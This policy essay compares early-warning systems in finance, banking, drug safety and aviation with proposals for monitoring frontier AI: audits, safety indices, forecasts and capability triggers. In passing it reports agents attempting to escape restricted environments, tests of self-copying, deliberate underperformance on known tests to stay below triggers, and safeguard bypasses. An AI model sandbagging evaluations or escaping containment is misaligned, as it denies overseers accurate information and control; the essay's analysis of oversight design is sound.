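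The grades measure disclosure as well as safety. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It does not grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely reveal it. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Reviewers also criticised its weak testing and its chatbot's sexualised images of real people, so the missing survey was not the only reason for the fall, but nobody can tell how much it contributed. The problem may be growing, because Stanford HAI found that developers became less open about their models in 2025.

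Companies do not pay for these grades, which removes the conflict of interest that affects most credit ratings. But the institute campaigns on AI policy, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised to call for a ban on developing superintelligence.

The survey produced some new information. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use.

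### Who hires the auditor

An auditor with access to confidential records could check claims that the Index relies on without verification. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception.

Six companies have made a voluntary pledge, under an accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledge sets no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Bills in Congress would go further. The table gives the July 2026 terms of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*) and the terms of the December draft of the SAFE AI Act, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,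 Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Who examines the developer | Who hires the examiner | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An outside auditor | The developer | The developer, since the pledge is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | An outside auditor, once a year | The developer, which may not tie payment to the result | The developer, which could choose another auditor the next year |
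| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | A federally licensed verifier, continuously | The developer | The developer could change verifier; the government could revoke the verifier's licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | The government |

Auditors can still have a conflict of interest when payment for favourable results is banned. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may expect to lose future work or access if its report is harsh. Auditors in other fields often limit the share of their income that comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It could stay under the limit by taking other clients, but few organisations have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people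 worldwide specialise in assessing frontier AI for outside bodies.

Insurers, a regulator's fund, business customers or an industry levy could pay auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The companies in the accord are due to hire their own auditors by the same date. Credit rating agencies paid by investors were often quicker to report bad news, which suggests that who pays an auditor could affect how soon it does so.

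Government evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees. But according to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If METR's current estimate of the doubling time holds, models' time horizon would grow 32-fold in that period. Government examiners can also hesitate, as those supervising Silicon Valley Bank did.

The bills would also produce warnings at very different speeds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have a year to hire its first auditor and, after receiving the auditor's report, 30 days to publish a redacted version. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model. The 72-hour limit, like California's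 deadline for reporting incidents, does not shorten detection lag.

An audit can go out of date within days or weeks because developers change their models often. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest attaching conditions to each certificate, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. If the developer changed one of them, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged until an auditor reviewed the change. When Fitch withdrew its rating of First Brands three days before the company's bankruptcy, investors had to work out for themselves what the withdrawal meant. A certificate that lapsed for a stated reason would be more informative, although frequent lapses over harmless updates would be false alarms.

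### Expert reports

The International AI Safety Report is closer to an official statistic. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, review the research on AI's abilities and risks, and an advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries. The first edition appeared in January 2025, but its text was finished on 5 December 2024. About two weeks after that, OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication.

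The report's leaders later decided that one edition a year was not enough. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, they wrote that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had been new in January and were "background infrastructure" by October. According to the first interim update, as quoted by Mila, significant changes could happen within months, "sometimes weeks".

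| Publication | Date | Time since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First edition | January 2025 | – |
| First update, on abilities and risks | 15 October 2025 | About eight and a half months |
| Second update, on safeguards and risk management | 25 November 2025 | Six weeks |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Ten weeks |

The updates shortened the wait for new information without requiring every expert to review the whole field again. But the first came more than eight months after the report it updated, and both came in the four months before the next edition. A fixed schedule would have spread them more evenly, though it might have missed a development that came just after an update.

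The first edition of the International AI Safety Report called the choice between acting on early evidence and waiting for firmer evidence an "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* bases its defence of California's law on the same dilemma. The AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) explains. That probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to support the report, but it leaves each of them to decide how much evidence is enough to act on.

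The UK AI Security Institute can report its own measurements, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models completed about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024. Success in simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Some safeguards also improved. Testers needed ten minutes to find a way past one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

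These results do not depend on what companies choose to disclose about their practices. They show what models can do in tests, but any harm also depends on who uses the models and what other defences exist. A two-year trend is useful for planning, but some of the early results were already quite old when the public first saw them in this form.

### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasts can in principle give warning years ahead, so their accuracy matters more than their publication dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, to predict AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

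The institute found similar errors on three other tests of AI ability. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. Four questions are a small sample, and one mistake about the general pace of progress could explain all four errors. Still, the superforecasters underestimated AI on these questions despite their good record on other subjects.

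Some later forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025. The best models scored about 75% that summer and 81% in November. In a review in early 2026, the team estimated that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted.

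In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, which looks close to the 27 hours that METR reported in November on its new tasks. She later came to think her prediction was much too cautious. That view looks less accurate than the original prediction, so forecasters don't always improve their forecasts by revising them.

Investors' reports are harder to judge. Benaich (2026) writes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that he makes predictions every year and later grades them. The three examples in his announcement all came true. To judge his record, a reader would also need to know which predictions failed and roughly how surprising each success was.

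These forecasts don't directly predict harm, but one survey tried to link AI's abilities to danger. In early 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Further testing found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, before the survey results came out in July.

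The experts' own figures therefore implied a fivefold increase in risk, years earlier than they had expected. But the 1.5% is only a judgement, and they made it before seeing which model would pass. The later trial, in which AI gave novices no significant help in a real laboratory, is a reason to doubt that passing a written test raises the risk so much.

### Could interest rates give a warning?

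Credit default swaps let investors profit from a company's failure, which gives them a reason to look for early signs of it. Investors couldn't profit from a bet on human extinction, because no one would be alive to collect the payout.

One way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI had not ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation on the $100, he gains on average as long as the chance that AI ends the world by then is more than about 35%. The bet is in effect a loan, and someone who expects the world to end before repayment is due should be willing to borrow at a high interest rate.

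Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to the whole bond market in a 2023 essay. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many investors expected either, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

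r = ρ + γg + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their spending, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that countries with higher real interest rates tended to grow faster afterwards. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years.

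The formula gives a large rise in interest rates only if investors are fairly sure the boom will come. The table shows how much each belief should raise the yearly interest rate on a 30-year bond. It assumes that γ is 1, that normal growth is 2% a year, and that after 20 years the boom would raise growth to 30% a year.

| Probability | Effect if AI causes the boom | Effect if AI causes extinction within 30 years |
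|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.3 percentage points | +0.4 points |
| 50% | +2.1 points | +2.3 points |
| 90% | +6.2 points | +7.7 points |

Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident that AI will bring either a boom or a disaster. But a 10% chance of extinction would be an enormous danger, and it should move the rate by less than half a percentage point, well within the range of ordinary changes. The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from about 1.5% in January 2023 to about 2.5% in late 2025. If AI had caused the whole increase, it would imply roughly a one-in-four chance of either outcome. Government borrowing and central bank policy could also explain the increase, and the rate alone cannot show which outcome investors expect.

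The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. With only a few releases over two years, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that investors treated new models as a warning.

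Critics of the interest-rate argument also question whether investors would respond as the model predicts. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Investors can also react late, as they did when US share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, with Covid-19 already spreading in several countries. An investor who bets that rates will rise profits only if other investors change their minds while the money is still useful. People who expect extinction can spend their savings sooner, but there may be too few of them to move a market as large as government bonds.

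### What insurers are willing to cover

Insurers have a more direct reason to study AI failures because they pay for some of them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

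An exclusion shows that an insurer does not want to cover a risk at the usual price. The insurer may think that losses are likely, have too little data to set a premium, or fear that many customers will claim at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI fault that caused 10,000 losses at once. This warning about how failures might spread came before any such event had happened. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly.

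Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures, so not all insurers consider AI uninsurable. Their premiums could become a useful signal if they published them every year for the same cover. A rise would still need careful interpretation, because it could mean that claims had increased, that AI use had grown, or that insurers wanted less business.

Premiums reveal little about the largest disasters because every policy has a limit. Suppose a policy pays at most $50 million, and the insurer expects a claim that large once in 1,000 years. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, whether the accident would do $50 million of damage or $50 billion. An AI company's shareholders are similarly protected, since they can lose no more than they invested. If the company could not pay for the damage above the policy's limit, the victims or the government would bear it, and neither the premium nor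 the share price would include that loss.

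## Remedies that have been tried, and their use in AI monitoring

Institutions in other fields have spent decades trying to get earlier warnings, and some of their remedies have been in place long enough for their effects to be assessed. Each remedy addresses only some causes of delay. For example, punishing a rating agency for missing a default may make it more willing to warn, but the company accounts it relies on will still be just as noisy.

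### Pressure on rating agencies

After Enron and the telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt, investors complained that credit ratings were late, and in 2002 Congress ordered the SEC to examine the rating agencies. Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), in *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties*, found that the agencies' ratings then became timelier, more accurate and less volatile. An agency that became timelier just by downgrading on weaker evidence should make more mistakes and reverse itself more often. Because all three measures improved, Cheng and Neamtiu concluded that the agencies had not been using the best available methods. This fits the finding by Berwart and colleagues that the lead of investor-paid agencies shrank after the reforms of 2002 to 2006.

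Pressure seems to have worked differently after the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the SEC to penalise them. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012. They counted a junk rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. The raw rate of false warnings fell from 45% to 39% after the act, as companies recovered from the recession. But when the study controlled for companies' finances and market conditions, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high as before. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in share prices roughly halved.

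Dimitrov and colleagues blame one-sided penalties. An agency may be sued for giving a good rating to a company that defaults, but nobody sues over a junk rating on a company that survives. The agency can protect itself by rating everyone lower, which makes each downgrade less informative to investors. The effect was strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, so Moody's and S&P had the most business to lose.

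The test is harsh, because most junk bonds survive any given year and a junk rating does not predict default within the year. *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) used a wider set of tests and reached a different conclusion. It included ratings that agencies had left unchanged, since leaving a rating alone implicitly confirms it. Of the bonds that defaulted before mid-2007, 27% had been rated investment grade a year earlier. None of the bonds that defaulted during or after the crisis had been, and false warnings also became rarer after the crisis. deHaan agrees that lenders relied less on ratings afterwards, but thinks this was because the agencies' ratings of mortgage securities had damaged their reputation. Lenders began using ratings more again a few years later, which supports his explanation. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit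 Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2023) also found that rating changes became more informative after the act, except for complex assets.

The act also ended an exemption that had let companies give the agencies confidential information without publishing it. With companies sharing less bad news privately, downgrades became less timely, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* reports that share prices stopped responding significantly to rating changes after the exemption ended, although bond prices still did. The act may therefore have made defaults harder to spot while raising the penalty for missing them.

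The findings from 2002 and 2010 can both be right, because an agency under pressure can either improve its analysis or warn on weaker evidence. Suppose an agency issues warnings about 100 of 1,000 companies and catches 12 of the 20 that will default. Better analysis might let it catch 16 with the same number of warnings. It could also catch 16 by issuing 200 warnings, but then 184 would be false, up from 88. A critic who counts only missed defaults would see the same improvement either way. The extra false warnings also do damage. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after Dodd-Frank compared with similar unrated companies.

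Lawmakers would face the same choice if they made AI auditors liable for their conclusions. Auditors would have reason to flag every powerful model if they could be punished only for missing a danger, and would wait if they could be sued only for a false alarm. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring auditors to log what they knew and when, then scoring their false alarms as well as their misses. This would address delay caused by blame or fees, but auditors would need access to the developer's evidence. Without it, they would be in the same position as the rating agencies after 2010, which faced greater legal risk and had less information.

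### A faster signal beside the slow one

Rating agencies have also kept their slow ratings and added two faster signals, outlooks and watchlists. A watchlist entry means the agency is reviewing the rating and usually expects to decide within about three months. This lets the agency respond to news at once without making a downgrade it might have to reverse.

Moody's put Enron on review for a downgrade on 16 October 2001, 47 days before the bankruptcy, but kept the company's rating at investment grade until four days before. In 2004, David Hamilton and Richard Cantor of Moody's reported that, across many companies, ratings predict default better when adjusted by one notch for an outlook and two for a watchlist entry. Some of the information missing from a slow rating was therefore already public in outlooks and watchlists, which a fund's rules or a loan contract might not refer to.

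Bannier and Hirsch, in *The economic function of credit rating agencies*, studied Moody's watchlists from 1982 to 2004 and found that putting a strong borrower on the list mainly gave investors better information. Listing a weak borrower seems to have worked as an unwritten deal, in which the company avoided taking more risk while Moody's decided whether to downgrade it. A provisional warning can therefore reduce a danger before anyone confirms it.

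An AI developer or a government testing institute could publish a similar notice when a model might be close to a capability threshold. OpenAI's statement that Astra "may meet" its Critical threshold and Anthropic's warning to investors about automated research were both close to this. A proper watch notice would also give the date by which the developer must decide and list what it will not do before then, such as giving more staff access to the model. Without a deadline, a company could leave every new model on watch indefinitely, and readers would learn nothing from the notices.

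Watch notices would mostly shorten publication lag, because a developer could disclose a suspicion without proving it. They would also help officials who need something to cite before they act. An outside body would have to receive each notice and check that the developer resolved it on time.

### Automatic triggers for banks

Since 1991, US law has required bank regulators to take specific steps as a bank loses capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses. Under this system, called prompt corrective action, an undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to rebuild its capital. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days. Congress wanted to stop officials from giving failing banks more time while the losses grew.

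The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results in *Bank Regulation* (2011). Between 2006 and the third quarter of 2010, 569 banks fell below the required capital levels. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure produced a loss for the deposit insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below those levels. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had first fallen below the levels and 29.1% for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower in the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

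The trigger came too late because capital is one of the last things to fall. Borrowers miss payments first, then the bank's earnings drop, and its capital shrinks only when it records the losses. The table shows GAO's figures for how long before failure each signal appeared. The figures cover slightly different groups of failed banks, and GAO looked back only two years for the watch lists and examination grades.

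| Signal | Time before the bank failed |
|---|---|
| Regulators put the bank on a watch list | Median of 631 days |
| Examiners lower the overall grade to 3 | Median of 508 days |
| Regulators take their first enforcement action | 180 days or less for half of the banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 |
| Capital falls below the required level | Two quarters or less for nearly half of the banks |

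So regulators had suspected most of these banks for well over a year, and much of the delay was action lag. The figures include only banks that failed, so they don't show how many banks on the watch lists recovered. But GAO also compared failed and healthy banks in a statistical model, and bad loans, earnings and concentrated lending gave useful warnings one to two years ahead. The model's estimated risk of failure in early 2008 averaged about 20% for banks that would fail without tripping the capital trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

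GAO's comparison of losses probably understates what the rule achieved, because it covers only failed banks and leaves out any that raised capital in time and survived. Regulators told GAO that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the trigger, and that the rule helps state officials close a bank when they are under pressure not to. But only 30 of the 569 banks were still open and out of trouble at the end of the period. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies that found higher average losses at failed banks than before the rule existed, although a severe crisis could explain part of the increase. The paper proposes a trigger based on how well a bank could cover its bad loans.

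According to *History of the Eighties*, a collection of studies from the deposit insurer, supervisors in the 1980s usually restrained troubled banks earlier than the later rule would have required. A late trigger is still useful as a deadline for officials who would otherwise do nothing, as long as they don't treat it as the normal time to act.

In 2011, GAO advised bank regulators to consider triggers for intervention based on unsafe practices as well as capital. The regulators raised the capital levels in 2013 but were still weighing the other triggers in June 2015. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022 and failed in March 2023, costing the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) then recommended that Congress consider such triggers, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. Regulators and Congress have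 therefore left the problem largely uncorrected for 15 years after GAO's audit explained it.

For AI, a count of serious incidents resembles a bank's capital, because it changes only after the damage. Test results, attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, and the extent of internal use are more like bad loans, which can change earlier. Frontier safety frameworks already tie some of these indicators to responses, but developers can rewrite the frameworks. A legal trigger would need a named agency with a duty to act and access to unreleased models, as well as a date on which lawmakers must review the indicators. It would address delay caused by blame and by the search for consensus.

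### Searching for harm instead of waiting for reports

In 2007 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system that searches medical records for side effects. The FDA started a pilot in 2009 and launched the full system, called Sentinel, in 2016. Insurers and health-care providers arrange their records in a common format, run the FDA's queries on their own computers and send back the totals, so patients' files generally stay where they are.

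Sentinel's main advantage over voluntary reports is that it counts people who took a drug and were fine. In 2011 the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner. Doctors may have been more alert to bleeding with a new drug than with warfarin, which they had prescribed for decades. In the pilot's data, new users of dabigatran had about half as many stomach and intestinal bleeds per day of treatment as new users of warfarin.

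That reassurance was partly wrong. The quick comparison had not adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger FDA study of older Americans in 2014 that adjusted for them found more stomach and intestinal bleeding with dabigatran, but fewer strokes and deaths. So exposure data can correct a misleading count within months, but a fair comparison may take longer.

Very rare harms still take a long time to find, even in millions of records. A rotavirus vaccine had been on sale for seven years when the FDA updated its warning about it in 2013. The update followed a Sentinel study that found one or two extra cases of a type of bowel obstruction per 100,000 first doses.

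The AI counterpart would send the same query to every large developer each month. A health agency might ask how many conversations concerned self-harm, and what share of those included a dangerous answer from the model. Developers would run the query on their own logs and return only the totals. Because no such system exists, Mengesha and colleagues had to apply one company's published figures to the whole industry. They also note that the EU's rules require developers to collect data after release but do not specify how to analyse them.

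Such a system would need common definitions, legal protection for users' privacy, and auditors who could check the queries against a sample of the records. It would reduce delays caused by noise and missing reports. It would not cover people who run an open model on their own machines, because the developer has no logs of what they do. It would also provide little information about harms that have never happened.

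### Protecting people who report near misses

On 1 December 1974 an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned the other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the next year NASA took over the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names before sharing findings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

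Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so many other things changed that nobody can say how much the reports contributed. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. A report also helps only if someone acts on it. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners near Washington's Reagan airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The data existed before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people.

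AI companies have near misses too. An agent may try to leave its restricted environment and fail, or an engineer may discover that a safety test had been broken for a month. Neither would normally count as a critical safety incident under California's law. A protected reporting system would let engineers report such events without losing their jobs or breaching confidentiality agreements, and would shield companies from penalties for honest mistakes that they disclose promptly. The body that receives the reports should be separate from the one that punishes developers, but able to send urgent reports to an agency that must respond within a fixed time.

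This remedy would mostly reduce detection lag and the delay caused by fear of blame. It would be particularly useful when several developers use similar methods, because one company's near miss may be the only warning another gets.

### How early an AI trigger has to be

Suppose that testing a model, deciding what the results mean and installing safeguards take nine months altogether. Suppose also that a dangerous ability doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR estimates for time horizon. If the work takes L months and the ability doubles every D months, the trigger must be no higher than this share of the danger level:

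2^(−L/D)

The ability doubles 2.5 times in nine months, so it grows by a factor of about 5.7 while the work is going on. The trigger must therefore be set at about 18% of the danger level. If the danger began at a time horizon of 100 hours, the work would have to start when the horizon reached about 18 hours. If the ability doubled every two years, the work could start at 77 hours.

This may still be too late if developers test only every three months, because a model could pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Allowing for that delay lowers the trigger to a tenth of the danger level. Measurement error also matters, because METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 extended far above and below 18 hours. Somebody also has to set the danger level. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that fast technical change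 has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models.

A lower trigger causes more false alarms, because some abilities that reach it will never become dangerous. Progress may stall, or the test may measure something harmless. Suppose that each time an ability doubles, there is a 30% chance that it goes no further. The table shows how many alarms each trigger would give for every ten abilities that become dangerous.

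| Time needed for the response | Trigger, as a share of the danger level | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 14 | 4 |
| 9 months | 18% | 24 | 14 |
| 12 months | 10% | 33 | 23 |

Lowering the trigger from 50% to 18% of the danger level more than triples the false alarms. The 30% chance of stalling is invented, and a higher chance would make the increase steeper. Acting on every alarm at the 18% trigger would still be worthwhile if failing to act on a real danger did more than 1.4 times as much damage as acting on a false alarm.

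Graded responses reduce the cost of false alarms. Suppose that a full pause in development costs 100 units. If every alarm at the 18% trigger led to a pause, the 14 false alarms would waste 1,400 units. The developer could instead begin building safeguards at 18%, which costs 10 units, and limit access to the model at 50%, which costs another 30. It would pause only if a model reached the danger level before the safeguards were ready. All 14 false alarms would lead the developer to begin building safeguards, but only four would reach 50%, so the waste would fall to 260 units.

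The saving depends on starting the slow work first. If the developer only ordered more tests at 18% and began building safeguards at 50%, it would have 3.6 months for work that may take most of nine months. Expensive measures can wait until 50% if they are quick, such as a pause. Developers can also shorten the response by preparing safeguards before any alarm. If that cut the response from nine months to 3.6, they could use the 50% trigger and have four false alarms instead of 14.

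### Objections to acting early

A published trigger invites gaming, as Goodhart's law predicts. Aggarwal and Jacques mention studies suggesting that strict capital rules may lead banks to make riskier investments. An AI developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, make little effort to bring out the model's full abilities, or keep its score just below the trigger.

Regulators can publish the threshold and the response but keep the test questions secret, let outsiders run some of the tests, and watch several indicators that are hard to manipulate at the same time. Secret tests are harder for the public to check, so an independent reviewer would have to examine them. Avoiding a trigger is sometimes good, since a bank that raises capital to do so becomes safer, as does a developer that removes a dangerous ability instead of hiding it.

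Needless pauses are a more serious worry. They delay useful products and research, and a careful company that pauses alone may fall behind a careless one. GAO makes a similar point about banks, which might take expensive and unnecessary steps to avoid a trigger. After several false alarms, staff and officials may also stop taking them seriously. Graded responses reduce these problems but don't remove them, since a developer would still have to start work on safeguards it might never need. The case for an early trigger is therefore strongest when the first step takes little money or effort and is easy to reverse, and when competitors have to follow the same rule.

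In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They favour resilience, meaning measures that limit damage and speed recovery whatever goes wrong. In their view, restricting powerful models could make society more fragile by leaving a few companies in control and fewer people able to build defences. They would put many safeguards outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

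They have also argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no comparable past events from which to calculate a rate and no accepted theory to use instead. This objection is especially strong against a trigger set at one sixth of the danger level, which relies on a forecast that growth will continue and a guess about where the danger begins. Forecasters have made large errors in both directions, which gives the argument some support. Resilience measures can be worthwhile even when the forecast is wrong. Better software security, for example, also protects against human hackers.

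But resilience also takes time to build. A government that wants hospitals to withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks has to decide when to begin and which systems to protect first, and early signals can help with both decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support gathering better evidence, including incident reports. Slow adoption across the economy is also less reassuring when a few users, or a developer's own agents, could do the harm. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's July test are an example. However, the outsider who rejected one agent's malicious code provided the kind of protection Narayanan and Kapoor want more of.

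Much of the disagreement is about how far people could repair the damage afterwards. A bank can refund customers after a fraud, and a company can restore its files from a backup, so waiting for clear evidence may do limited harm. An engineered epidemic could kill many people before a vaccine was ready. Even a strong public health system would benefit from several months' notice, and money released by an early trigger could go first to vaccine capacity and disease surveillance, which would also be useful in a natural epidemic.
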